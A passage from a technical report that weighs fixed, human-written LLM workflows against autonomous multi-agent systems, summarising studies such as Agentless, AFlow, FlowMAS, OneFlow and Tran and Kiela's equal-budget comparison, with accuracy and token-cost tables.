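| Two agents in parallel, messaging at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |

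The unaware parallel agents used more tokens than the single agent and did far worse, so a smaller budget can't explain their failures. The lead agent came much closer to the single agent, solving two fewer tasks among the conflicting pairs and three fewer among the others. These differences are too small to show that delegation lowered the success rate. But for each solved task, the lead agent and its subagents used about 1.7 times as many tokens as the single agent on conflicting edits (1.58 × 62 / 58) and 1.3 times as many on shared interfaces (1.18 × 86 / 77). Across six combinations of harness and open-weight model (a model whose files anyone can download), the lead agent's average success rate was 14 and 13 points below the single agent's on the two types of task, and its recorded token use was also lower.

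Further runs support giving each piece of code one writer. When Mediratta and colleagues gave both parallel agents the text of both requests and a way to talk to each other, success on conflicting edits rose to 56%. Pairs that named one agent as owner of the disputed code, as most did, succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Agents may have found it easier to agree on an owner when the task was easier, so this is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

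Yan's advice to share full histories fared less well. When two agents worked in turn, the later agent overwrote the earlier one's work in 15% of handoffs, and in 30% when it was shown a history of earlier edits. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own request. But the history left out the request behind the edits, whereas Yan asks developers to share the whole record.

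Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often parallel writers clash in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues found interference in only 1 of 834 runs on pairs of changes that the developers of Django, a web framework, had accepted. Interference occurred in 97% of runs on tasks built to conflict. The low figure may understate the problem, because human developers and reviewers had probably already made the accepted changes compatible. The rate for unreviewed work by agents is unknown.

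### Common ground with fixed workflows

Like fixed workflows, Yan's approach limits which agents may act. When only one agent can change the program, a supervisor can follow every change through a single history, and the reviewing agent can't make changes of its own. Some of Cognition's remedies are also fixed steps, such as reviewing each pull request or requiring a call to the stronger model when a merge conflict arises. The manager pattern is harder to supervise because there are several sessions to inspect.

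The main difference is that Yan's agent still plans for itself. It chooses what to read, what to change and when to stop, so a developer can't predict the steps or the bill, even knowing that only one agent will write. With the manager pattern, the agent also decides how many children to start, which makes the design an autonomous multi-agent system in this report's terms. Devin delegates large tasks when it judges that doing so makes sense. Cognition says that by default Devin starts child sessions without asking, so users who want to approve each batch have to change a setting.

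The academic tests do not settle whether the agent should have this freedom. They compare one agent with several, but in every case people had already divided the work. Even the lead agent in the table was told to give each request to a separate subagent, so its results show what delegation costs but little about how well a model plans.

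## The case for fixed workflows

Advocates of fixed workflows argue that when people already know how to do a job, letting a model plan it afresh on every run adds cost and new ways to fail. Anthropic made a similar argument in *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, six months before it described its research system. The company had worked with dozens of teams and found that the most successful ones used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks. For many applications, it wrote, a single model call is enough if the prompt includes relevant documents and a few worked examples. The guide gives no figures, but Anthropic charges by the token, so it has little obvious reason to recommend using fewer tokens.

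For the investor's thirty companies, the fixed workflow makes three model calls per company and one at the end, 91 in all, so the bill varies mainly with the length of the annual reports. Developers can also test each step separately. For example, they can run the extraction step on a hundred reports whose revenue figures they already know, and improve its prompt without changing the other steps. If a revenue figure in the finished report is wrong, there are few likely causes: the program fetched the wrong document, the extraction step misread it, or a later step introduced or missed the error. An agent could have reached the same wrong figure through many different sequences of steps, and may follow a different sequence on the next run.

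A fixed workflow also limits what the system can do. The extraction step needs no tools, so an instruction hidden in an annual report might corrupt the figures but couldn't make that step send an email or delete a file. Developers can restrict an agent's tools too, but an agent that does the whole job in one context needs all the tools for it, and usually has them available while it reads untrusted text.

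### Anthropic's workflow patterns

In the simplest pattern, *prompt chaining*, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and ordinary code can check each output between calls. For example, a model writes an outline, then writes the full document only if the outline meets certain criteria. This takes longer than a single call, but Anthropic expects better accuracy because each call has an easier task.

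In *routing*, one call classifies the request, and code then sends it to a prompt or model meant for that type. A company might send common customer questions to a cheap model and unusual ones to a stronger model. With a separate prompt for each type, it can improve its refund prompt without making its technical support answers worse. In the investor's workflow, a router could send requests about private companies to a trade register lookup instead of a search for an annual report.

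*Parallelization* runs several model calls at once, either on separate parts of a job or on the same question, in which case the answers are put to a vote. In the *evaluator-optimizer* pattern, one call writes a draft, another criticizes it, and the two repeat. The model may influence the number of rounds, but developers write the loop and can set a limit. In all these patterns, the model supplies the content of each step, and code determines which step can follow.

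### Agentless and software repair

In 2024 many research groups and companies were building agents to repair software, where every fault is different. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the agents were necessary. They pointed out that an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem and that an early mistake could affect every later turn, which developers then struggled to trace back to its source. Their system took GPT-4o through the same three phases for every problem: locating the fault, drafting repairs and selecting one.

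To locate the fault, the software gives the model the bug report and an outline of the project's files and folders, and prompts it to list the files likely to contain the bug. A text-similarity search adds other files, and the software keeps the three ranked highest. It then gives the model only the class and function headings from those files, and the model selects the relevant ones. Given the code for these, the model lists the places to edit. The software samples this list four times, in case one set of locations is wrong.

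The model drafts ten repairs for each set of locations, 40 in total. Each repair is a short search-and-replace edit, which is cheaper than rewriting a whole file and gives the model less opportunity to invent code.

Selecting a repair is harder, because the project's existing tests can show that a repair breaks something but not that it fixes the newly reported bug. The model therefore writes 40 candidate tests that try to reproduce the bug. The software runs them on the unrepaired program, discards any that don't reproduce the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then runs the existing tests on each repair, leaving out those whose results the model predicts a correct fix would change, and keeps the repairs that cause the fewest failures. If any of these repairs pass the new test, it keeps only those. Finally, it submits the repair that occurs most often, ignoring differences such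 as spacing and comments.

Xia and colleagues tested Agentless on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench problems focused on bug fixes. The table compares Agentless with four agents whose code was public.

| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 (32.0%) | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 92 (30.7%) | Not published | – |
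| OpenDevin with CodeAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 (26.7%) | $1.14 | $4.28 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 74 (24.7%) | $0.14 | $0.57 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 (23.0%) | $1.62 | $7.04 |

Agentless solved more problems than any other open-source tool in the comparison. Eight closed-source products did better, and the best solved 43%. None of their developers published a cost per problem. One of the eight, Isoform, was built on an earlier version of Agentless.

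However, Moatless, an agent using the same model, cost a fifth as much per problem as the Agentless workflow and about a quarter as much per solved problem. Agentless solved 22 more problems, at an extra cost of $7.64 for each. It cost more partly because its 40 repairs and 40 tests take a lot of tokens, but they also give it many chances to get a problem right. A developer could run Moatless five times for the price of one Agentless run, so this is not an equal-budget comparison.

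The result is still relevant to the dispute over planning because it compares a human-written plan with plans that models made as they worked. It suggests that in 2024 a human-written plan could match or beat the open-source agents at a moderate price. It gives little evidence about autonomous teams, since the agents in the table essentially worked alone.

Because the steps were fixed, Xia and colleagues could also measure each one separately. When the model chose from the outline of files, it found the right ones for 78.67% of problems, at a cost of $0.02 per problem. The text-similarity search found them for 70.33%, at a cost of $0.04. The submitted repairs covered the right file for 69.7% of problems but the right lines for only 35.3%. Many failures therefore probably began with the choice of where to edit, although a correct repair can sometimes be made elsewhere. The tests written by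 the model were a clear weakness. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 problems, but the human developers' fix passed only 94 of those tests.

### SWE-bench after Agentless

OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate GPT-4o and its o1 models on SWE-bench Verified. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), a paper on training general-purpose reasoning models, still used a simplified version of Agentless for the same benchmark. A fixed procedure is convenient for training because the model can practise writing repairs without also learning to plan actions and use tools.

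By early 2026, newer models could solve most of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark was in doubt. Xia and colleagues had already found that 4.3% of the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Lite contained the exact solution, 10.0% left out critical information and 5.0% suggested a misleading solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

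The later scores are therefore weak evidence that agents now outperform fixed workflows. A model can score well by reproducing a fix from its training data, and models improved a great deal after 2024, whatever procedure they followed. The 2024 comparison is somewhat more reliable because every system faced the same faulty problems, but it used several models, some of which may also have been trained on the fixes.

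### Simple procedures on HumanEval

Agentless is fairly elaborate. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared much simpler procedures with three published systems, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The three systems run the model's code and, if it fails, debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on the mistake.

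The simplest procedure, *retry*, calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops as soon as the code passes the example tests supplied with the problem. *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, so later attempts differ more from the first. *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model and switches to the next of three more expensive models each time the code fails a test.

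| Procedure | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| One call to GPT-4 | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best version of LDB at 39% of the cost. The cheaper version of LDB cost slightly less than warming and was only about two points less accurate. Warming scored about five points more than LATS for less than 2% of the cost. LATS and Reflexion did no better than a single call to GPT-4.

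Elaborate procedures could also be harder to budget for than Retry, which makes at most five calls. In a check with an older version of GPT-3.5, LATS had not finished one of the problems after five hours, and Kapoor and colleagues counted that problem as a failure.

These results support simple procedures over elaborate ones, but they are only indirect evidence against autonomy, because the three elaborate systems also follow loops that people largely designed. The simple procedures also depended on example tests, and the investor's report has no such tests to show when a retry has succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection may help with harder programming tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

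### Searching for a workflow and keeping it

Designing a good workflow takes time and skill. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the job by having a model try out many workflows on sample tasks. The best one then runs unchanged on later tasks of the same kind. Although a model writes the workflow, developers can inspect and test it before use, as they would any fixed workflow.

AFlow represents each workflow as a short program containing model calls. It starts from an almost blank program and a set of ready-made operators for common steps, such as reviewing an answer or choosing among several. Before the search begins, it sets aside a fifth of the benchmark, runs this starting program on it five times, and keeps the problems on which scores vary most as the sample tasks.

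Each round of the search starts by choosing an existing workflow to modify. The candidates are the highest-scoring workflows so far and the blank one, which remains available so that the search can start afresh if it gets stuck. With n candidates, the probability of choosing workflow i is

P(i) = 0.2 × 1/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max)),

where sᵢ is its score and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favors those with higher scores.

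Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes one change to the chosen workflow, such as rewriting a prompt or adding an operator. It has a record of whether each earlier change to that workflow helped. AFlow runs the new version five times on the sample tasks and records the average score. The search stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores no longer improve.

Some changes to a workflow make it less accurate. In one round of a search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding a step that reviewed and altered the answers reduced accuracy. In another round, having the model rephrase each problem first put too much emphasis on the word "discount" and also reduced accuracy.

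Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, using GPT-4o-mini to run the workflows. AFlow averaged 80.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-written method, which runs the same question through the model five times and takes the most common answer. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, and the 5.7% gain they report is relative. Against the best hand-written method for each benchmark, the gain ranged from 0.7 points on GSM8K to 9.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

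Automatic search does not always help. An earlier method, ADAS, averaged 67.2% in the same comparison, below the 72.8% GPT-4o-mini scored with one direct call. A workflow that suits one model also may not suit another. GPT-4o-mini scored 90.8% on HumanEval with a workflow that AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5, compared with 94.7% with the workflow found using GPT-4o-mini itself. Developers who change models may therefore have to repeat the search.

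### The cost of the search

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of designing a system from the variable cost of running it. In one experiment, they spent about $2.70 finding cheaper prompts for a GPT-3.5 system that answered questions. The new prompts cut the running cost by 53% with similar accuracy, and the savings covered the extra design cost after roughly 1,300 questions.

AFlow's search is a larger fixed cost. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one search of up to 20 rounds. That adds about 44 cents per task if the workflow handles a hundred tasks, but less than half a cent if it handles ten thousand. The search is worth the money for a company that processes the same kind of request every day, but not for an investor who wants one report.

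*FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports training and running costs separately. The method trains a small network to assemble workflows one operator at a time. The training rewards accurate, cheap workflows and encourages the network to try unfamiliar arrangements and combine operators that contribute different information. Like MaAS, FlowMAS assembles a workflow for each question, whereas AFlow uses one plan for all questions. The table shows results on HumanEval with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

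| Method | Accuracy | Tokens for search or training | Tokens for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 65.1% | 6.25 million | 13.69 million |
| MaAS | 62.7% | 0.22 million | 1.15 million |
| FlowMAS | 69.6% | 0.38 million | 0.90 million |

Even on this small benchmark, running AFlow's workflow took more than twice as many tokens as finding it. AFlow selects workflows by their scores on the sample tasks, so it can choose one that uses many more tokens but is only slightly more accurate. Running FlowMAS took about a fifteenth as many tokens as running AFlow's workflow, a difference that would soon matter more than the tokens it saved in training.

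Wang and colleagues tested their own method, FlowMAS, against rivals they ran themselves, so its lead needs confirmation. Their figures also give AFlow some independent support. With GPT-4o-mini, AFlow averaged 5.9 points more than one direct call across the six benchmarks, compared with 7.5 points in the original paper. With the Llama model, it averaged 8.2 points more than ReAct, in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. This compares a fixed plan with an agent, but the questions were short and the budgets were not equalized.

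Both methods still relied on people to choose good operators. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of operators from 10 to 20, adding irrelevant ones such as a writer of fictional stories, AFlow's accuracy on HumanEval fell from 65.1% to 58.8%, and FlowMAS's fell by four points. AFlow's search also took 235 minutes instead of 97.

A search also needs sample tasks and a numerical score. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCo-op* that open-ended scientific work often lacks these. In genomics, for instance, the same list of genes can support several plausible interpretations, depending on the tissue and the disease. Without a way to score the answers, AFlow can't determine which workflow is better. People can still write a workflow by hand, but they can't easily check whether it is good.

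### What companies deploy

Teams with working products seem mostly to prefer predefined steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, although the model may have planned some of these short runs itself. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and caution against reading the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

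This preference apparently had more to do with reliability than with cost. Reliability was the interviewed teams' biggest difficulty, and to improve it they limited what their systems could do. They told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts who would otherwise do the work. These findings weaken the argument that fixed workflows save money, at least where the alternative is a doctor's or a senior engineer's time, but support the argument that such workflows are easier to control. Fixed steps still required some maintenance, and some teams had to keep old models running because newer ones broke their prompts and procedures.

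### Tasks whose steps nobody can foresee

The most serious objection to fixed workflows is that they fail on tasks whose steps nobody can predict. Anthropic accepts this in the same guide that recommends simplicity, and advises using agents for such open-ended problems. It suggests the orchestrator-workers pattern, in which a model chooses the subtasks, for programming jobs where the number of files to change and the changes each file needs depend on the task.

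Such a failure can also be hard to notice. The investor's workflow may produce thirty accurate paragraphs that all pass their checks but don't mention the pending merger. Testing each step would not reveal the problem, because the existing steps all work as intended and the step that would have covered the merger was never written. An agent could also miss the merger.

Defenders of fixed workflows reply that many of the tasks companies pay for are not like this. Systems in the study by Pan and colleagues prepare clinicians' requests for insurance approval, help sales staff with customer care and sort reports of software incidents. Such work comes in large volumes, so the same exceptions recur. Developers can add a branch for each of these and send other exceptions to a person. Defenders can also point to Agentless, which suggests that the steps may be predictable even when their content is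 not. Every bug is different, but most can reasonably be handled by finding the fault, drafting a repair and then testing it.

The three phases used on SWE-bench Lite's self-contained problems may not suit a request to redesign part of a program. The study of deployed systems covers only work that companies had already automated, and they may have chosen those tasks because predefined steps could handle them. The study can't show how much paid work is too unpredictable for a fixed workflow. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately give up some capability to keep control, but they did not measure how much.

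## Whether the gain remains at equal spending

Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, which suggests that teams of agents may do well because they use more tokens, however they are organized. Comparisons at equal budgets can separate the effect of spending from that of organization. Most of the tests described here compare one agent with several, or one context with several, and few address whether a model or a person should write the plan.

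### What to hold equal

Spending can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can favor one side. When the agents in a team each read the same instructions and documents, the team's input tokens multiply even if the agents do no more reasoning. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would have penalized teams mostly for duplicated prompts, so the researchers matched only output tokens, including hidden reasoning.

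Comparing systems at equal dollar cost gives yet another result, because providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored. Two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in dollars, according to *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026). Buyers will care about dollar cost, but it makes more sense to match the amount of reasoning when asking the narrower question of whether several agents reason better than one.

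### Tran and Kiela's test

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems using equal numbers of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model generates while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. It used multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts to answer, such as where the mother of a certain film's director went to university. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without tools.

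The single agent received the whole budget in one call. Five multi-agent designs had to divide it:

- *Sequential*: a planner lists steps, agents carry them out in turn, and a last agent combines the results.
- *Parallel subtasks*: a planner lists independent subtasks, and agents work on them side by side.
- *Parallel roles*: two agents try to answer, a third collects facts, and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
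- *Debate*: two agents answer, criticize each other and revise.
- *Ensemble*: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

People fixed the arrangement in the last three designs. The first two are closer to generated workflows, because a model writes the list of steps and software then runs it. No design let a lead agent start more agents after seeing the first results, so the test doesn't cover autonomous multi-agent systems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across the four models and both sets of questions.

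| Budget (thinking tokens) | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A single agent had the highest average at 500 tokens and above. Its lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens but 0.3 at 10,000, which is too small to mean much. Tran and Kiela also reworded the MuSiQue questions in case the models had memorized the originals, and a single agent still beat the sequential team.

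The budgets were ceilings, however, which the systems did not have to reach. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used an average of 1,462 as a single agent, 4,465 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble. It scored 27.1% alone and about 24.5% in either team. The near tie at the highest budget therefore understates the single agent's advantage, because the teams used far more tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is the main case in which a team did better at a high budget. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8% and a single agent scored 42.8%, but the interface reported 6,615 thinking tokens for debate and 1,522 for the single agent. A single agent told to weigh several interpretations before answering scored 43.6%. Differences this small deserve little weight, especially as some of the published error ranges can't be right. The 95% interval for debate's score, for example, is 46.1%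 to 47.7%, which excludes the score of 45.8%.

The way the budget was split may also have hurt the teams' performance. Tran and Kiela gave each agent an equal share, regardless of how hard its part was. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* uses a common pool, which is more favorable to teams. Separate shares can stop a run while much of the total budget is unspent. One arrangement in *OpenCollab* (2026), a study of coding teams, split 1.5 million tokens into separate shares for three agents, and 92% of runs stopped because the agent responsible for submitting the work had used up its share. Those runs had used only 0.9 million tokens on average.

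An analysis of 1,175 MuSiQue questions suggests why the sequential team did worse than the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted away from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

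### The exception at 100 tokens

At the smallest budget, every team except the ensemble beat one agent on average. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither a team nor a single agent can reason usefully in 100 tokens. Another reason to discount it is that their detailed figures suggest the spending wasn't equal.

Google's interface treats a requested thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. On FRAMES, with 100 tokens requested, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was 84 tokens as a single agent, which scored 36.8%, and 281 as a sequential team, which scored 65.4%. The sequential team's average lead at this budget was about 13 points on the two Gemini models, but only about 2 on Qwen3 and DeepSeek, where the limit held. Much of the team's lead at this budget probably comes from unequal token use, which the test was meant to remove.

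A different problem appears at large budgets, where the reported token count can far exceed the visible reasoning. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent, the interface reported 1,687, but the visible reasoning was only 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. A request for 1,000 had produced almost as much. The interface may count reasoning that it doesn't show, so nobody outside Google can tell how much thinking a larger budget produces.

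A team makes several calls and gets some visible reasoning from each. At a requested 1,000 tokens, the sequential team on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 693 visible tokens, compared with 390 for one agent. A researcher comparing systems by requested budget could therefore attribute a gain to the team's organization when it came from extra reasoning. Tran and Kiela compared requested budgets and could not correct for this difference, so their Gemini results may make the teams look better than they are.

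### The information argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. In their argument, Y is the correct answer, C is everything in the single agent's context, and M is the messages that the agents in a team pass on.

1. The agents compute M from C, perhaps with some randomness. M can therefore tell a reader about Y only what it has taken from C.
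2. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), because processing C cannot create new information about Y.
3. Write P(X) for the lowest error rate that any reader of X could achieve, and take the best rule for guessing Y from M. A reader who has C can compute M first and then apply the same rule, with the same rate of error.
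4. Hence P(C) ≤ P(M), and a perfect reader of C can't do worse than a perfect reader of M.

Suppose C contains the investor's thirty annual reports and M contains thirty summaries of them. Someone reading the reports could reach any conclusion that a lead agent reaches from the summaries, because they could write the same summaries first. They could also check a footnote that the summaries left out.

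The proof is sound, but it assumes a perfect reader, one that already grasps everything its context implies, and it doesn't include a token budget. By the same inequality, a model's reasoning can't add information about the answer, because the model computes that reasoning from the question. A perfect reader would therefore gain nothing from reasoning, but the single agent's average rose from 29.0% to 41.8% when its budget rose from 100 to 1,000 tokens. Real models have to work out what their context implies, and the inequality doesn't establish whether one agent or several will do that better with a given number of tokens.

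Tran and Kiela accept that models use their context imperfectly. If a model can effectively use only a degraded version of its context, C′, the theorem no longer guarantees that I(Y;C′) ≥ I(Y;M), and a team may do better than a single agent. They tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens by corrupting the model's reasoning text before it gave its answer. When random tokens replaced 30% of the reasoning, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. At 70%, the team did better, scoring 22.5% against the single agent's 20.0%.

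Masking 70% of the text also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting 70% did not, and neither did adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences. The team did overtake the single agent, but only when the text was extremely damaged, for example with most of it replaced by random words, which agents don't normally encounter. The irrelevant sentences are more like the clutter an agent meets in practice, though 30 sentences are far less text than thirty annual reports. It is still unknown how much clutter a single agent can handle before a team does better.

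The other assumption is that the agents compute their messages from C alone. This fails when subagents search the web. A subagent that opens a trade register may find revenue figures that were never in the lead agent's context, and its message then contains information about Y that C lacks. The theorem would hold again if C were redefined as everything the subagents read. But in the earlier example of ten subagents reading 150,000 tokens each, a single agent would then have to read, pay for and make good use of 1.5 million tokens. The theorem therefore does not apply to research systems like Anthropic's, and Tran and Kiela leave tools out of scope.

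*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts some of the missing costs into the theory. It charges for each agent's work and for every message, which one agent has to write and another has to read, and it limits how much an agent can take in. A chain of agents with L handoffs, x tokens of work per agent and messages of m tokens costs about

(L + 1)x + 2mL.

If four agents each use 2,000 tokens for work and hand off three 500-token messages, with each message counted once when written and once when read, the total is 8,000 + 3,000 = 11,000 tokens. Messages take over a quarter of that budget. Longer messages lose less information but leave fewer tokens for the work. On this account, whether a team does better at equal spending depends on how much information its messages lose and how many tokens they use, so it can't be settled in advance.

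### One model playing every role

Even if dividing a job into roles helps, the roles may not need separate agents. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, took workflows in which every role used the same model and ran each in a single conversation. At each step, the software adds the next role's instructions, and the model replies with all the earlier text in view. The workflow's code still determines which role comes next, so the test compares separate contexts with a shared one while keeping the plan constant.

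A shared context can save money because the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. The model can store the intermediate values it computes for each token in a KV cache, so in a continuing conversation it needs to compute them only for new text. If three successive steps require 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of context, each including the one before, separate agents that store nothing process 6,000 tokens in total, while one conversation processes 3,000.

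Xu and colleagues show that the two arrangements should produce the same results, apart from chance, if tools behave predictably, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the model generates text in the same way in both. Their proof also assumes that every role sees the whole history. In practice, separate agents often see only part of it, so the results can differ.

They tested workflows from AFlow, the automatic search method described earlier, and from their own method, OneFlow. OneFlow searches much like AFlow but uses two models to write each new workflow, one to propose an improvement and the other to revise it to reduce the cost. It scores candidates on performance minus a penalty for cost, and tends to produce workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. The table shows the average score and total running cost across six benchmarks of programming,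 mathematics and question answering, all run with GPT-4o mini.

| Workflow | Separate agents: score | Cost | One conversation: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 | $6.28 | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | $2.14 | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Moving AFlow's workflows into one conversation cut the cost by 35% and the average score by 1.2 points. Scores on most of the benchmarks changed little, but on HotpotQA, another set of multi-hop questions, the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 while the cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. OneFlow's score did not fall after the same change. OneFlow with separate agents already cost 66% less than AFlow because it found shorter workflows, and this saving was larger than what either method saved by sharing a context. On TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark that requires tools, one conversation again matched the success rate of separate agents at a lower cost.

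The dollar savings from sharing are estimates. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini through its provider's interface and calculated the cost as though stored text were free to reuse. Providers do charge a small amount for it. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $0.50 per million tokens of stored input and $5.00 per million tokens of new input. The calculation also ignores that separate agents can reuse their own earlier text, so the real difference is probably smaller.

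In a direct measurement with Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, sharing a context hardly changed the speed. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds in one conversation and 55.0 seconds with separate agents, while OneFlow's took 4.8 and 4.3 seconds, respectively. Accuracy with AFlow's workflow rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

These savings require all the roles to use the same model, because one model can't reuse another's stored values. They therefore don't apply to Anthropic's team of research agents, which combined Opus with the cheaper Sonnet. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues used AFlow to design workflows that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These did about as well as the best single-model workflows or somewhat worse, but the researchers expect carefully designed mixtures to do better.

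In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lead a team on large programming tasks and used a cheap model, Luna, for exploring and planning. This team achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. Luna lowered the score when it wrote the code. The financial case for separate agents may rest largely on combining strong and cheap models in this way.

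### Budgets that one agent cannot use

Those who favor teams can reply that equal budgets matter little if a single agent can't make good use of a large one. Tran and Kiela's figures support this, since going from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens raised their single agent's score by only half a point. In *OpenCollab*, one coding agent was allowed 2 million tokens but stopped after 1.3 to 1.4 million on average. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of harder software tasks, found that performance levels off or falls at high token use, as agents repeat searches or get stuck in failed repairs. A buyer willing to pay for a better answer than one agent can give then has to spend the money some other way.

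Besides running a team of agents, a system can spend extra tokens on repeated attempts. The ensemble in Tran and Kiela's test does this and uses a model to judge the attempts. Its score rose 14 points between 100 and 10,000 tokens, but it only matched a single agent that reasoned for longer.

The coding studies don't show teams finishing sooner, so they don't support the reply's appeal to elapsed time. Most of the three-agent teams in *OpenCollab* took 44 to 59 minutes, while the single agent took 28 to 30. Samway and colleagues found that teams took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as one agent. The teams in both studies also used more tokens, so neither study shows how long a team would take at equal spending. *AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) set limits on both time and token cost, but compared multi-agent designs only with one another.

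### Long coding tasks and web research

Samway and colleagues ran their teams on ProgramBench, which gives an agent a working program without its source code and asks it to write a new one that behaves the same way. Teams scored higher than a single agent on the 200 tasks but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers looked for the arrangement that gained the most per extra dollar rather than matching budgets, so their results don't show how well one agent would have done with the same money.

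Cao and colleagues compared an autonomous multi-agent system with a single agent, Claude Code, at equal spending on long coding tasks. Both used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks were to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics processors, and make them as fast as possible. In the multi-agent system, a supervisor agent decided during the run which agents to create, what each should do and when to reorganize them.

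On a kernel used to run DeepSeek-V3, the single agent's best version ran at 0.51 times the speed of one written by experts, and the team's ran at 0.74 times. The team also led on the other three tasks. The single agent tried the faster type of hardware instruction, gave up after repeated errors, and spent the rest of its budget tuning an easier design. When the team got stuck on the same problem, the supervisor assigned one agent to it full time and another to keep improving the rest of the program. The problem took several more teams to solve.

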